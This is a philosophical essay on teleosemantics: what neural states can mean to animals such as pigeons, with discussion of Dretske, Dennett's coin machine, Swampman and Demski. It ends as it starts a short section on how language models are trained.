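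A set of 68 artificial edge detectors separated animate from inanimate photographs about as well as the pigeon cells did. It also picked out man-made objects, which the cells did not, so the cells were probably doing more than detecting edges. When Azizi and colleagues contrasted the two brain areas, they may partly have been comparing the two sides of the brain. Of the cells in the higher area, 32 were on the left and four on the right, while in the entopallium six were on the left and 29 on the right. Anderson and colleagues later found that entopallium cells distinguished the rewarded from the unrewarded artist only on the left.

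In the recordings with paintings, half the birds earned food for pecking at Picassos and half for pecking at Monets. Cells in the entopallium and the mesopallium ventrolaterale fired more for the rewarded artist's paintings, whichever artist that was, so these visual areas respond to more than a painting's style. The firing may partly reflect preparation for the peck, because the researchers analysed roughly the first half-second of each presentation, when the birds were about to peck.

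They also recorded from the nidopallium caudolaterale, an area that has some of the same functions as the prefrontal cortex in mammals. While a painting was on the screen, the cells' average response did not differ between artists. Cells in the left hemisphere fired more when food arrived than at the same point in trials without food, as would any cell that responds to food.

In this task, as in most others, the rewarded pictures look alike, call for the same action and lead to food. Kirsch, Vlachos and colleagues (2009) separated these three factors in *Neuronal encoding of meaning*. Their pigeons had to move their beaks when they saw a heart or a lightning bolt, and keep still when they saw a triangle or a cross. Either correct response earned water. The two shapes in each pair had little in common except what the bird had to do, so a cell that responded to both shapes in one pair and neither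 in the other was not responding to appearance.

The researchers recorded from 96 cells in the nidopallium caudolaterale of two birds, a beginner that was right 57% of the time and an expert that was right 80% of the time. They classed 15 of the beginner's 42 cells and 22 of the expert's 54 as selective for one pair. Only three of the expert's cells responded to a single shape, the lightning bolt. In the beginner, the most common selective response came when water arrived after a beak movement. In the expert, more of the selective cells fired before the water, and a few fired soon after the shape appeared. Dopamine cells in mammals show a similar shift during learning, from the reward to the signal that predicts it. Güntürkün and colleagues propose that this part of the pigeon's brain learns through dopamine which visual features to connect with which action. The evidence for a shift in the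 pigeons is only suggestive, because the researchers compared two birds rather than following one as it learned.

Most of the selective cells favoured the shapes that called for movement. They did not fire when the birds moved their beaks between trials, so they weren't simply driving the beak. But the water came two to five seconds after a heart or lightning bolt appeared, and five and a half seconds after a triangle or cross. Pigeons may value water less when they have to wait longer for it, and Kirsch and colleagues regard a difference in expected value as the simplest explanation of the selectivity. If so, the cells grouped the shapes by how good the coming reward was rather than by what the bird had to do. An experiment with equal delays could distinguish between these explanations.

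## What a door can mean to a pigeon

Suppose a pigeon gets grain for pecking whenever it sees a door, and learns to do this almost perfectly. Some group of cells in its brain now fires in one pattern for doors and in other patterns for other things. We might say that the first pattern means "door". This pigeon is hypothetical, but real pigeons have learned to pick out trees and Monet paintings in much the same way.

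The claim at issue is that what a neural state can mean to an organism is limited to what matters for something the organism can do. If that is right, the firing of a pigeon's cells can't mean very much to the pigeon if it can only peck or not peck, even if those cells respond differently to many of the things it sees. An experimenter might decode "open wooden door with a brass handle" from the cells and still be wrong about what their firing means to the bird.

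### Deriving the limit

The claim follows fairly directly from consumer-based theories, on which a signal's content is the condition that explains how the response to it succeeded. As *Teleosemantics* recounts, vervet monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard alarm call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. These different responses give the three calls different contents. If vervets had always looked all around them at both the eagle call and the snake call, that response would have worked equally well for either predator. Both calls would then mean something like "eagle or snake", even though a biologist could still tell from the sound which predator was near.

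Looking around would have worked just as well if the predator had been a snake, so the eagle call need not mean "eagle", even if an eagle was there every time the call helped a listener. The same reasoning turned "fly" into "frog food", and anyone who doubts it in the frog's case should doubt it here too.

*Communication and Representation* (2020) describes a simple model by the philosopher David Lewis that makes the reasoning more general. A sender perceives the state of the world but can only produce signs, while a receiver perceives only those signs but can act. The sender's rule pairs states with signs, the receiver's rule pairs signs with acts, and the payoffs depend on which acts go with which states. If the receiver responds to two signs with the same act, the sender could merge them into one without changing anyone's payoff.

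Behaviour also limits content on Neander's theory, but more loosely. Her theory bases content on what selection shaped the producer to respond to, and selection can't favour a visual system for telling open doors from closed ones unless the difference between openings and barriers has at some time affected what animals did. Pigeons' ancestors had to find gaps to fly through, so a trained pigeon might see a door as open even if openness never mattered in its training.

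### Four objects and two responses

Suppose that on each trial the pigeon is equally likely to see an open door, a closed door, an open window or a wall, and that a neural state, N, takes a different form for each. Picking out one of the four takes two yes-or-no questions, so N carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

The bird gets grain for pecking at either door, open or closed, and for pecking at nothing else. It therefore needs to know only whether the thing is a door, which takes 1 bit. Suppose the grain is worth 10 units and pecking takes 1 unit of effort, so that the bird gains 9 units by pecking at a door and loses 1 by pecking at anything else. A bird that pecks at everything averages (9 + 9 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 4 units per trial. One that pecks only at doors averages (9 + 9) / 4 = 4.5, so the first bit adds half a unit per trial. A second bit, distinguishing open doors from closed ones, leaves the average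 at 4.5.

Now let the bird fly through openings as well, with something it wants on the other side.

| Object | Does pecking pay? | Does flying through pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Open door | Yes | Yes |
| Closed door | Yes | No |
| Open window | No | Yes |
| Wall | No | No |

No two rows are the same, so the two responses together separate all four objects, and the bird uses both bits.

This assumes that the bird has time both to peck and to fly. If it can do only one per trial and flying is worth more, it will fly through the open door and the open window, peck at the closed door and ignore the wall. That makes three groups with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, so the bird uses (½ × 1) + (¼ × 2) + (¼ × 2) = 1.5 bits. The difference between an open door and an open window now matters only if the bird's needs vary. When it is hungry it pecks at both kinds of door, and when it wants to get out it flies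 through both kinds of opening. The bird uses 1 bit in each case, but a different one, so a state that serves both needs has to distinguish all four objects.

The arithmetic limits how many distinctions N can mean to the bird, but not which ones. If an experimenter had rewarded pecks only at open doors and walls, the bird would still have used 1 bit. Even in the original training, the bit the bird uses doesn't obviously mean "door". Millikan's theory arguably gives it the content "a peck brings grain here", by the same reasoning that led to "frog food". Neander's theory gives it a content closer to a description of how doors look.

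### What people know about doors

A bird with both responses still lacks the human concept of a door. To this bird, an open door is something that gives it food when pecked and that it can go through. A hole in a hedge next to a grain dispenser could do the same, and the bird's behaviour would not distinguish the two. People know that the same door can be open at one time and closed at another, and that someone can open or close it. They also know that a door leaning against a wall in a builder's yard is still a door, although nobody can go through it.

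People can also think about doors without planning to use one. Someone may wonder whether the neighbours locked theirs, or notice that a drawing of a house has none. In *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a commentary on Shea's more recent book about concepts, Heemskerk and Piccinini say the book's central theme is that concepts mediate between language-like thought and the simulation of perception and movement. A person who hears that the back door sticks can imagine pushing it with a shoulder and can also conclude that the guests should use the front door, but a pigeon gains neither ability by learning to peck for grain.

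The human concept of a door may consist in this wider range of behaviour, but it could equally be that people can do more with doors because they have a richer concept of them. The claim about repertoire is compatible with either view, since it only limits content to what the organism can do.

### What counts as something a bird can do

On a strong version of the claim, N means to the pigeon only what affects its present behaviour. A weak version also counts possible behaviour, including whatever the bird could learn to do.

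The strong version is implausible unless present behaviour includes what the bird is ready to do when it has a reason. A pigeon that has just eaten its fill won't peck at a door, but it would be absurd to say that N loses its meaning until the bird is hungry again.

An account of what a door means to a pigeon should also include the use of one state for different goals. *What are representations for?*, a set of slides by Cao (2022), cites Kim Sterelny's idea of a decoupled representation, a state that tracks some aspect of the world but does "not have the function of controlling particular behaviors". Suppose N's form for an open door can lead the pigeon out when it is frightened, lead it in when it is cold, and keep it away when there is a cat on the other side. The grain reward then has little to do with the state's success, but every one of these responses depends on there being an opening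 in that place. Extra goals therefore add distinctions and also move the state's content away from the reward and towards the object.

Learning extends the repertoire further. *Artificial and Biological Intelligence* describes how Wasserman taught pigeons to sort slides into two arbitrary groups, one of cars and people and the other of chairs and flowers. The birds then learned a new response key for just one kind of slide from each group. When Wasserman tested them on the other kinds, they chose the group's new key 72% of the time, compared with 87% for the slides they had practised. Cars and people look nothing alike, so the birds must have carried the new response over because both had earlier required the same one. A pigeon's states can therefore guide more than the responses it has practised.

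Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* describes a person doing something similar. In Japan late at night, a flashing red light means a driver must stop, while a flashing yellow light gives right of way. A Japanese colleague who was learning to drive in Germany saw a driver slow down at a flashing yellow light on an empty road, and realised that yellow there worked like red in Japan. He could then predict, without ever having seen it happen, that traffic on the crossing road would not give way. Unlike Wasserman's birds, which transferred a response, the colleague drew a conclusion about what other people would do.

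Animals can also combine separate skills. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) describes a bird that had learned to peck a small model banana, climb onto a box, push a box towards targets and open a door. When Epstein put the banana out of reach and the box behind the door, the pigeon quickly combined all four skills to reach the banana. For this bird, a closed door had become something to open on the way to something else, which it could never be for a bird that only pecks at pictures. The pigeon may not have planned its solution. Epstein tentatively explained its behaviour using established behavioural principles, and tested only one bird. To plan, a pigeon would have to use its neural state for the door before acting, to compare what would happen if it opened the door or left it closed.

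### How learning puts a state to work

Buckner calls teleosemantics "backward-looking" because it appeals to how evolution or learning recruited a state in the past. Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* gives the most detailed account of how learning recruits states.

Dretske worried that meaning might explain nothing. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words has nothing to do with it. Similarly, the electrical properties of neural state N might be enough to move the pigeon's beak, whatever N means. Dretske's answer depends on distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets off an event, while a structuring cause explains why that trigger has that effect. A visitor who presses a doorbell triggers the ring. The electrician's wiring is a structuring cause, because it is part of why pressing the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light.

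Applied to the pigeon, the account has four steps:

1. Before training, N already varies with doors, but it has no special influence on pecking.
2. The bird pecks at various things. Pecks at doors bring grain and other pecks don't.
3. The grain strengthens the connection between N's door patterns and pecking.
4. The connection grew because those patterns occurred when there was a door. If they had occurred with walls, pecking in response to them would have gone unrewarded.

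The fact that N indicates doors is a structuring cause of the pecking. N has acquired the function of indicating doors, so on Dretske's theory it now means "door". N indicated openness too, but the grain came whether or not the door was open, so openness played no part in forming the connection. Dretske's theory gives the same limit as the calculation and adds a mechanism that produces it. If the bird later learned to fly through openings, a second connection would form, this time because N indicates openness.

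Critics reply that the bird's current wiring is enough to explain its peck, however that wiring came about. Dretske could accept this for the beak's movement. But the behaviour he wanted to explain was N's causing that movement, and the training is part of that explanation. This seems fair for a habit, but it is less clear how it applies to a bird that uses N in a new way, as Epstein's pigeon used its door-opening, because no reward had yet shaped that combination. Step 4 also leaves Buckner's problem about rewards unsolved, since N could just as well mean "handle" if every door in training had one.

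### When an animal has a concept

Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, distinguish recognising an X from recognising something as an X. A person can learn to sort distributors from other car engine parts by their shape without knowing what a distributor does. This person recognises distributors, but not as distributors. Someone who knows their function could identify one with a completely different shape, and might reject something that merely looked like one. Allen and Hauser think the experiments with slides of trees and people show only that pigeons have the first ability, though they don't deny that pigeons might have concepts.

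They propose two tests for whether an animal has a concept of something. The animal should be able to gather information about the thing through various perceptual cues and use that information in a range of situations. It should also be able to change what it takes as evidence for the thing. An ant that removes dead nestmates fails the second test if it keeps responding to the same chemical no matter how often the chemical appears on living ants.

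An animal that is fooled may still have the concept. Buckner points out that anyone might mistake a horse for a cow if the horse wore a good enough cow costume, smelled of manure and stood near a loudspeaker playing moos. For Allen and Hauser, the important question is whether the animal becomes more careful after being fooled.

They illustrate the tests with two imaginary experiments on whether animals have a concept of death. In one, researchers hide a loudspeaker and play a vervet mother the recorded distress call of her dead infant. If she looks towards the speaker as usual, that is no evidence that she has the concept. If she starts searching, she may think the infant is nearby, or the call may have surprised her. The most interesting result would be no response, because a mother who thought her infant was only missing would have good reason to search. Young vervets are rarely away from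 the group for more than an hour or two. But a lack of response would be hard to interpret, because she might not have heard the call.

In the other experiment, researchers would give an animal a drug that makes it seem dead and let its companions see it revive. They would later repeat this with the same animal and then with a different one. If the companions stopped treating a drugged animal as dead but still responded normally to seeing an animal killed, they would have changed what they count as evidence of death. Allen and Hauser acknowledge that both experiments face practical and ethical problems.

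The vervet experiment supports the claim about repertoire in a way that Allen and Hauser don't discuss. Searching makes sense for a mother whose infant is missing but not for one whose infant is dead, and this difference would separate the two contents. If vervets never searched for anything, it is hard to see what could make a mother's state mean "dead" rather than "missing", or the reverse.

The same tests could apply to doors. A pigeon might learn about an opening from sight, a draught or the creak of a hinge, and use what it learned to feed, escape or wait. The second test could use a doorway painted on a wall. A bird that flew into one and afterwards checked for a draught before flying at others would have changed what it treats as evidence of an opening, whereas one that flew less often at flat-looking doorways might only have lost a habit. Allen and Hauser recognise this difficulty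 and assume that the vervets' response changes too fast for ordinary unlearning. Speed is an imperfect guide, though, because pigeons can learn some associations quickly, and Wasserman's birds transferred what they had learned without needing anything as rich as a concept of cars.

### Content that nothing uses yet

*Representation and unexploited content*, by Robert Cummins and colleagues, challenges the repertoire claim most directly. Unexploited content is content in a representation that the system containing it can't currently use. Cummins and his colleagues argue that any theory of content fit to support cognitive science must allow for it, and that teleosemantics can't.

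Suppose a pigeon has an inner map of its loft and uses it only to find which perch is next to which. The spacing of the map also matches the distances between the perches, but the bird can't use that match yet. When it becomes able to, it judges its flights well from the start. A natural explanation is that the map represented the distances all along. But if content comes from use, the map didn't represent them until after the success that the content was supposed to explain.

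Cummins and colleagues suspect that philosophers have missed this because they confuse representation with indication and tend to think of representation as reference. A cell that fires at doors indicates them one at a time, so its content can seem to be nothing more than its job. A map has a structure, and more may follow from that structure than anyone has yet used. Even so, many philosophers who favour map-like representations think that use matters. Artiga (2026) describes a view he calls structuralism, on which such states are representations because a system uses their correspondence with something to accomplish a task.

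In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), the philosopher Edouard Machery and the neuroscientist John Krakauer took especially blunt positions on whether a representation has to be in use. Machery said that a map of Paris buried in his garden is still a map of Paris, even if no one will ever use it again. Krakauer held that representation happens at the moment of use, so an old phone number is not a representation while nobody is recalling it. Cao replied that a memory in a standard format for retrieval is very different from unstructured information. She seems right. People who fear losing their memories fear having nothing left to recall, and Krakauer would have to describe that as losing something other than representations. But Machery's map doesn't settle what is true of brains, because people made it to show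 Paris.

Latent learning is a second difficulty. In a 1930 experiment, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it. Once the experimenters put food at the end of the maze, these rats almost immediately did as well as others that had found food there from the beginning. They must have learned a good deal about the maze before they had any use for it.

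Animals can also perceive finer differences than they act on. In behavioural tests, mice distinguish far fewer angles than an experimenter can decode from their visual cortex. Koenen and colleagues found a similar gap in the pigeons that looked at shapes and striped patterns without having to sort them. The birds' pecking reflected the difference between the two kinds of picture less strongly than the cells' firing did. If content included only the distinctions that show up in behaviour, much of what these animals seem to see would mean nothing to them.

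### How well the replies work

A defender of the repertoire claim can distinguish content from information that is available for use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties of an inner state: it carries information, the information is useful for the organism's goals, the information is in a usable format, and the organism uses it. Signals from the retina, for example, carry useful information about what an object is, but later stages have to process them before the information is in a format that is easy to use. In these terms, the pigeon's map carried useful information about distance before the bird used it. That is enough to explain why the bird did well when it started using the map. The explanation requires the map to match the distances, but the match need not have been part of the map's content.

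Error is harder for the defender to explain. Suppose one part of the map is too compressed, and the bird misjudges its first flight there. Cummins and colleagues can say that the map was already wrong. The defender has to say that it only failed to match the distances under one of countless possible ways of pairing the two, and that nothing had yet made this pairing the right one. This is consistent, but it means that the map misleads the bird on its first flight and begins to misrepresent distances only later, though the map has not changed.

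Teleosemantics can allow for some content that an animal has never used. The pigeon's map can include a perch it has never visited, just as a honeybee's dance can indicate a new place. The objection works only for a new kind of content, such as distance in a map that the bird has used only for the order of the perches.

The strong version of the claim fails to account for latent learning. Tolman and Honzik's rats weren't using the layout of the maze to reach food, yet it would be strange to say that they started to represent it only when the food arrived. The weak version can account for this, because the rats could use what they had learned. A teleosemanticist can add that natural selection favoured the ability to store layouts because stored layouts were often useful later. Baker and colleagues observe that learning to solve a maze is a different task from solving it and makes different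 information useful. Dretske's account fits less easily, since the stored layout hadn't yet caused any rewarded movement. He could reply that he was explaining only the kind of content that explains behaviour.

When a pigeon's perception is finer than its actions, the obvious test is more training. An experimenter could reward the pigeon only for pecking at open doors. If it still couldn't do this after long training, that would suggest that the second bit in N never reaches anything that guides the bird's behaviour or learning. On the weak version, the bit would then mean nothing to the pigeon, which seems right. If the bird learned quickly, the second bit could be part of what N means. But the training might instead have changed what the state means, as with Bergman's frog that learns to ignore pellets. Brain areas can take on new roles. Baker and colleagues mention a region for recognising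 written words that may have evolved to represent faces and objects.

"Could learn" also needs a limit. With unlimited training or surgery, a pigeon might come to use almost anything that affects its eyes, so the weak version would exclude hardly any of the information in its brain. It seems reasonable to count only what the bird could learn with its existing abilities in the kind of surroundings it lives in. That boundary is vague, but it clearly excludes a good deal, including anything that only a computer with the recordings could extract.

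Even with that limit, the weak version only rules out some contents and doesn't determine what a state means. It also doesn't follow from consumer-based theories, which tie content to past successes rather than possible ones. If a pigeon that has flown through openings all its life breaks a wing and never flies again, N can still mean on these theories that there is an opening to fly through, because that is what made N useful. But a use that the bird could learn tomorrow gives N no content today. The weak version therefore needs a separate argument, and the best one is probably that a content which could never affect what the bird does or learns would explain nothing about the bird. Cummins and colleagues could answer that a state can have a content whether or not that content explains anything.

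A completely paralysed person is the hardest case for both versions. When she sees a door open, her visual state surely means as much as it ever did, though she can't move. A defender has to count thinking as something she can do, such as expecting someone to come in or remembering later that someone did. Baker and colleagues accept internal use of this kind, and give the example of cells that hold something in working memory even though it never turns out to matter for action. But if every internal effect counted, one cell's influence on the next would be enough, and the claim would exclude almost nothing. The defender could count only those internal effects that can change what the organism learns, decides or plans. The paralysed woman's state easily meets this condition, but the second bit in the pigeon's N meets it only if the bird could learn to treat open and closed doors differently.

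## Swampman and the coin machine: does history fix meaning?

If past successes fix content, a state can keep its meaning in a pigeon that will never fly again, and a state with no past has no meaning. Daniel Dennett used a simpler example, the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine, which he called a "two-bitser" because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a physical state, Q, and accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q. The laws of physics explain both results equally well, so nothing in the device makes its response to the discs a mistake. It is a mistake because the people who built, bought and use the machine want it to take quarters.

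Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. A coin dealer told Dennett that standard vending machines can't distinguish US quarters from quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck the Panamanian coins from quarter stock. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but accepting a quarter-balboa, which was an error in the United States, is now correct, and accepting a US quarter is now an error.

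It is harder to say when Q stopped meaning "US quarter", even if, as Dennett imagines, the machine has a counter that stood at 1,435,792 when it left the United States and went up by one with the first Panamanian coin. Dennett follows Millikan in thinking that the answer depends on why the machine is in Panama. If its new owners chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If it got there by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but Q gains a new meaning as people come to rely on the machine, which they might do out of habit without ever deciding to. Dennett thinks this is a problem for John Searle, who held that only artefacts have functions and that their creators supply them.

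### Derived and original meaning

A state has derived meaning if it gets its meaning from the thoughts of people who make, use or interpret it, and original meaning if its meaning doesn't come from anyone else's thoughts. Searle, Fodor and Dretske could all agree that Q's meaning is derived, so it wouldn't trouble them if there were no fact about exactly when it changed. Dennett argues that the same is true of animals and people.

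His zoo frogs, which live on pellets, are a parallel case. If some detect pellets better than others and so leave more offspring, there will soon have been selection for detecting pellets, but it would be a mistake to ask in which generation there had first been enough selection.

Dennett extends the argument to people with a thought experiment borrowed from Hilary Putnam. While you sleep, someone moves you to a planet that has no horses but has another species that looks exactly like them. You wake up, see one and think "horse". Putnam would say that you are wrong. Dennett replies that this depends on whether your concept covered only the species on Earth or anything that looked like it, and you may never have had a reason to settle that. He also retells a story, without vouching for it, that people in Siam once had a word for cats but had only ever seen Siamese cats. When they discovered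 other breeds, their earlier use of the word need not have determined whether it applied to them. Dennett concludes that human meanings are "just as derived" as those of frogs and coin machines.

The comparison is a good argument for one part of this conclusion, that what is inside a machine, a frog or a person doesn't fix meaning by itself. It supports the other part less well, because the machine also gets its meaning from owners who want quarter-balboas, and their wanting already has content. Nobody assigned the frog's visual system its function. It has that function because frogs that caught more flies had more offspring. *Teleosemantics* describes natural selection as a "blind" designer for this reason. The meaning of the frog's signal depends on its history, but that meaning doesn't come from anything that already has meaning.

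In another of Dennett's thought experiments, you want to be alive in the year 2401, so you have your body frozen and build a robot to protect it. For four centuries the robot must find energy, avoid dangers and make its own plans. If its states have only derived meaning because you built it to serve your interests, then human states have only derived meaning too, because natural selection built people, in effect, to preserve their genes. But genes have no thoughts from which human states could derive meaning. The argument therefore seems better at defending the robot than at showing that human meaning is derived. It gives some reason to doubt that being built for a purpose is enough to make all of a thing's meaning derived.

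### A copy without a past

If functions that nobody assigned depend on history, something without a history has no such functions. The standard test of this idea is Donald Davidson's 1987 story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Swampman walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to greet them in English. It moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices any difference.

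On standard teleosemantics, content depends on functions, and functions depend on past selection or learning. Selection didn't shape any part of Swampman, and he hasn't learned anything, so his organs have no functions and his brain states have no content. On this view, he doesn't see that there is a chair when he steers round one, and he hasn't made a mistake if he walks into a glass door.

Davidson accepted a similar result, but for a different reason. He thought Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends because it had never met them. Millikan explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Davidson was concerned with the missing personal history, while her own 1984 story of an accidental double was about the missing evolutionary history.

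According to the theory, the chemistry in Swampman's brain is the same as in Davidson's and moves his body in the same way, but his states are not true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Many people find this very hard to believe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why consciousness makes it harder. Many philosophers think that what you are conscious of at a given moment depends only on the physical state of your body. If so, Swampman has a sensation of red when he looks at a red door. It presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske responded by denying that consciousness depends only on the body. Neander and Papineau instead deny that a conscious state must have content.

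### Millikan and Neander: the intuition is wrong

Millikan and Neander hold that Swampman has no thoughts, however natural it is to believe that he does. In 1700 it would have been natural to believe that there could be water without H₂O. On the usual philosophical view this was never possible, because water is H₂O, whether or not anyone knew it. Similarly, if thoughts are states with a certain kind of history, Swampman could exist but could not have thoughts. Neander attributes the mistake to our habit of inferring a function from the appearance of design. The habit is reliable in nature, where anything as intricate as an eye has come from a process of selection, but it misleads us about Swampman.

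Millikan also tries to show that the dispute isn't just about words. She argues that science studies "real kinds", whose members are alike for a reason, so that we can learn about some of them by studying others. Students can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog, because frogs inherit their genes from a common pool and similar pressures keep weeding out harmful mutations. Davidson and other humans form a real kind of this sort. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, because they have the same inner constitution, but it doesn't follow that Swampman and other humans do. You could infer from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which you couldn't infer from studying people in general.

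Millikan considers the reply that humans generally salivate by reflex, so Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too. She accepts the inference, but says that it depends on Swampman's resemblance to one particular man and doesn't reflect any empirical connection between Swampman and humans as such. No single science could therefore cover both.

This is less convincing in practice. If Swampman got appendicitis, a surgeon could operate on him as on anyone else, and the operation would work because of how his insides are arranged. The surgeon wouldn't need to know which human he resembled. Millikan's argument supports the claim that Swampman isn't human, but not the more surprising claim that his neural states don't represent anything.

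The comparison with water has a similar weakness. Being H₂O explains what water does now, such as when it boils and what it dissolves. Davidson's history explains how he came to have his brain, but Swampman's brain does the same things without that history. A critic can say that if thought has a hidden nature, it is more likely the present organisation that the two men share. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* (2025) defends Swampman differently. It treats him as an illustration and holds that the standard objections don't apply to him in that role.

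### Papineau: a possibility is not a counterexample

Papineau once gave much the same reply as Millikan and Neander, but he later developed a different one in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, and he restates it in *Teleosemantics*. He argues that teleosemantics is a claim about what representations have turned out to be in the actual world, where everything that represents has a history of selection. Being able to imagine a Swampman with thoughts doesn't refute this claim, just as being able to imagine water made of something else doesn't refute chemistry. Unlike Neander, Papineau can allow that Swampman would have thoughts. He even accepts that if such a creature really existed, teleosemantics would be false.

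Schulte objects that this reply concedes too much. Teleosemantics was meant to explain what having a content consists in. If a creature could have contents without any history of selection, then having contents can't simply consist in having states with such a history, even if the two always go together. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, attacks the reply on different grounds, arguing that one can make a similar objection without a fictitious creature. One might look for a real case among the first bearers of useful new traits, such as the mutant bacterium's ability to digest a new sugar.

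Another problem concerns what representation is supposed to explain. For Papineau, its main use is to explain success. If I believe there are lobsters in a bay, I set my traps there, and if the belief is true, I catch lobsters. Swampman could do the same, and the same explanation seems to work for him. It is then unclear why the history should matter, and not just the pattern.

Papineau answers that complex and useful mechanisms never arise by chance in practice, and that anyone trying to understand one has to ask what its parts are for. He compares representations to watches. We could call anything portable that keeps time a watch, whether or not anyone designed it, but he thinks this would be pointless because all the actual examples have designers. This fairly describes how people investigate watches and brains. But he admits that the point about investigation is heuristic, meaning that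 someone could in principle work out the mechanism without knowing its history. If so, the point gives us a reason to study a representation's history, but not much reason to think that the history makes it a representation.

### Shea: functions can start late

On Shea's theory, Swampman's states have no contents at first but come to have them later, because even an organism without ancestors can get functions from its own learning or survival. Suppose Swampman meets an alligator on his way out of the swamp and backs away. Once backing away has helped to keep him alive, avoiding predators can be one of his functions, and the states that guide him in avoiding them can have contents.

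The main difficulty is that Swampman represents an alligator only the second time he backs away from one, even though his brain works in the same way both times. A defender can reply that the first escape was a fluke, like everything else about him at that point, whereas by the second there is a record of success to explain. This is reasonable for an escape, but it doesn't help with states that have never been useful. Millikan mentions thoughts about molybdenum, a metal that most people never deal with. Davidson had presumably heard of it, so Swampman would have a corresponding state, but he might never use it. That state might then never mean anything, even after his states for doors and alligators had become as meaningful as anyone's.

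### Functions without a past

Some philosophers avoid the problem by giving up historical functions. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this account, unlike Cummins's, a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping would contribute to fitness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nanay applies the account only to the representations that guide action most directly. Such a state represents a condition if carrying information about that condition would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's state for an alligator therefore has content from the start.

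But many things would contribute to an animal's fitness, so the frog's signal might again mean "uninfected fly with no crow nearby". Nanay needs to limit which possibilities count, and Millikan had already argued, against similar earlier theories, that only history can provide such a limit.

Millikan's example is Swampman's supposed thought of his wife. The people he actually responds to don't settle whom the thought is about, because he may mistake his wife's sister for his wife in the garden and never find out. So the theory has to include encounters that he could have had. But in some of those his wife is wearing a perfect disguise, and in others a stranger from Australia who looks just like her has moved in down the road. Excluding these cases as abnormal requires a standard for what is normal. For Davidson, the circumstances in which he learned to recognise his wife could provide that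 standard. Swampman has no such circumstances, so nothing makes one set of conditions normal for him. Even a theorist who doesn't share Millikan's conclusion needs to answer this argument.

Gualtiero Piccinini takes functions to be regular contributions to an organism's goals, which makes content depend less on history. On his account, a sensory state represents a condition if the system that produces the state has the function of making it carry information about that condition, and if the state can guide the organism's response to the condition. The population that determines whether a contribution is regular may extend into the past, so the account isn't entirely free of history.

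It is again unclear what counts as normal for Swampman. Suppose Davidson had a pineal gland that had never been able to secrete melatonin. It would be defective, because other people's glands contribute something that his doesn't. Swampman has an identical gland. If he is the only member of his population, no gland in that population has ever secreted melatonin, so his has no such function and isn't defective. If his population includes humans because he resembles them, Piccinini has to say how much resemblance is enough. Millikan points out that a series of possible objects, each differing from the last by one molecule, leads from any swamp person to an elephant or the Eiffel Tower.

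### Demski's version

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski keeps the idea of purpose but relies less on biology. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he proposes that something means what it has been optimised to reflect, whether by evolution, a person or some other process. A street map is about the streets because someone worked to make it match them.

Lies look like an exception, because someone who says "the sun is green today" isn't trying to match the facts. Demski replies that society works to keep words matched to things by correcting misuse and discouraging lies, and that this larger effort gives the sentence its meaning.

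Whether Swampman's thoughts mean anything depends on what "optimised" means. In the historical sense, a thing is optimised only if some past process optimised it. In what Demski calls the structural sense, a thing is optimised if assuming that it is lets us predict well what it is like, just as we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that they are good. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense, and so is a cloud of gas somewhere in the universe whose particles happen, for an instant, to spell out "1+1=2". If we want to say that the gas means nothing, the historical sense is the natural choice, but then Swampman's first thoughts mean nothing either. Demski thinks we can choose which sense to use, rather than having to discover which is correct.

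James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's essay, thinks we can distinguish Swampman from the gas because Swampman has systems that produce inner states and systems that use them, and the gas has neither. This seems right, and it is closer to how teleosemanticists usually think about representation. But Diacoumis acknowledges that without a history, several users might fit the same state, and it may be unclear whose needs determine its content.

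Demski also suggests that the historical sense could give Swampman meaningful thoughts quite soon. As he looks around and thinks about where he is, his brain adjusts his thoughts to fit his surroundings better, so it becomes the process that optimises them, and he doesn't have to survive an alligator first. The gas, by contrast, disperses at once. But a brain can change its states without optimising them for accuracy. Demski needs a reason to say that Swampman's brain is trying to get things right and sometimes fails, and its history doesn't yet provide one.

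## Language models trained on text

Unlike Swampman's brain, which has the right organisation but no past, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) has a long and well-recorded past, nearly all of it spent on text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how companies build one. In pretraining, the program receives part of a text from a collection that often runs to trillions of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the program's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model continues a text plausibly but doesn't reliably answer questions, so companies train it to do that on sample conversations. They then use human ratings to shift its answers towards norms such as helpfulness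 and honesty. Companies also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as doing sums or writing programs that have to pass a test.

As a language model processes a text, it assigns each token a long list of numbers, called a vector, which each layer of the network revises using the surrounding tokens. Philosophers disagree about whether these vectors mean anything and, if they do, whether they are about the world or only about text.

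### What each stage of training selects

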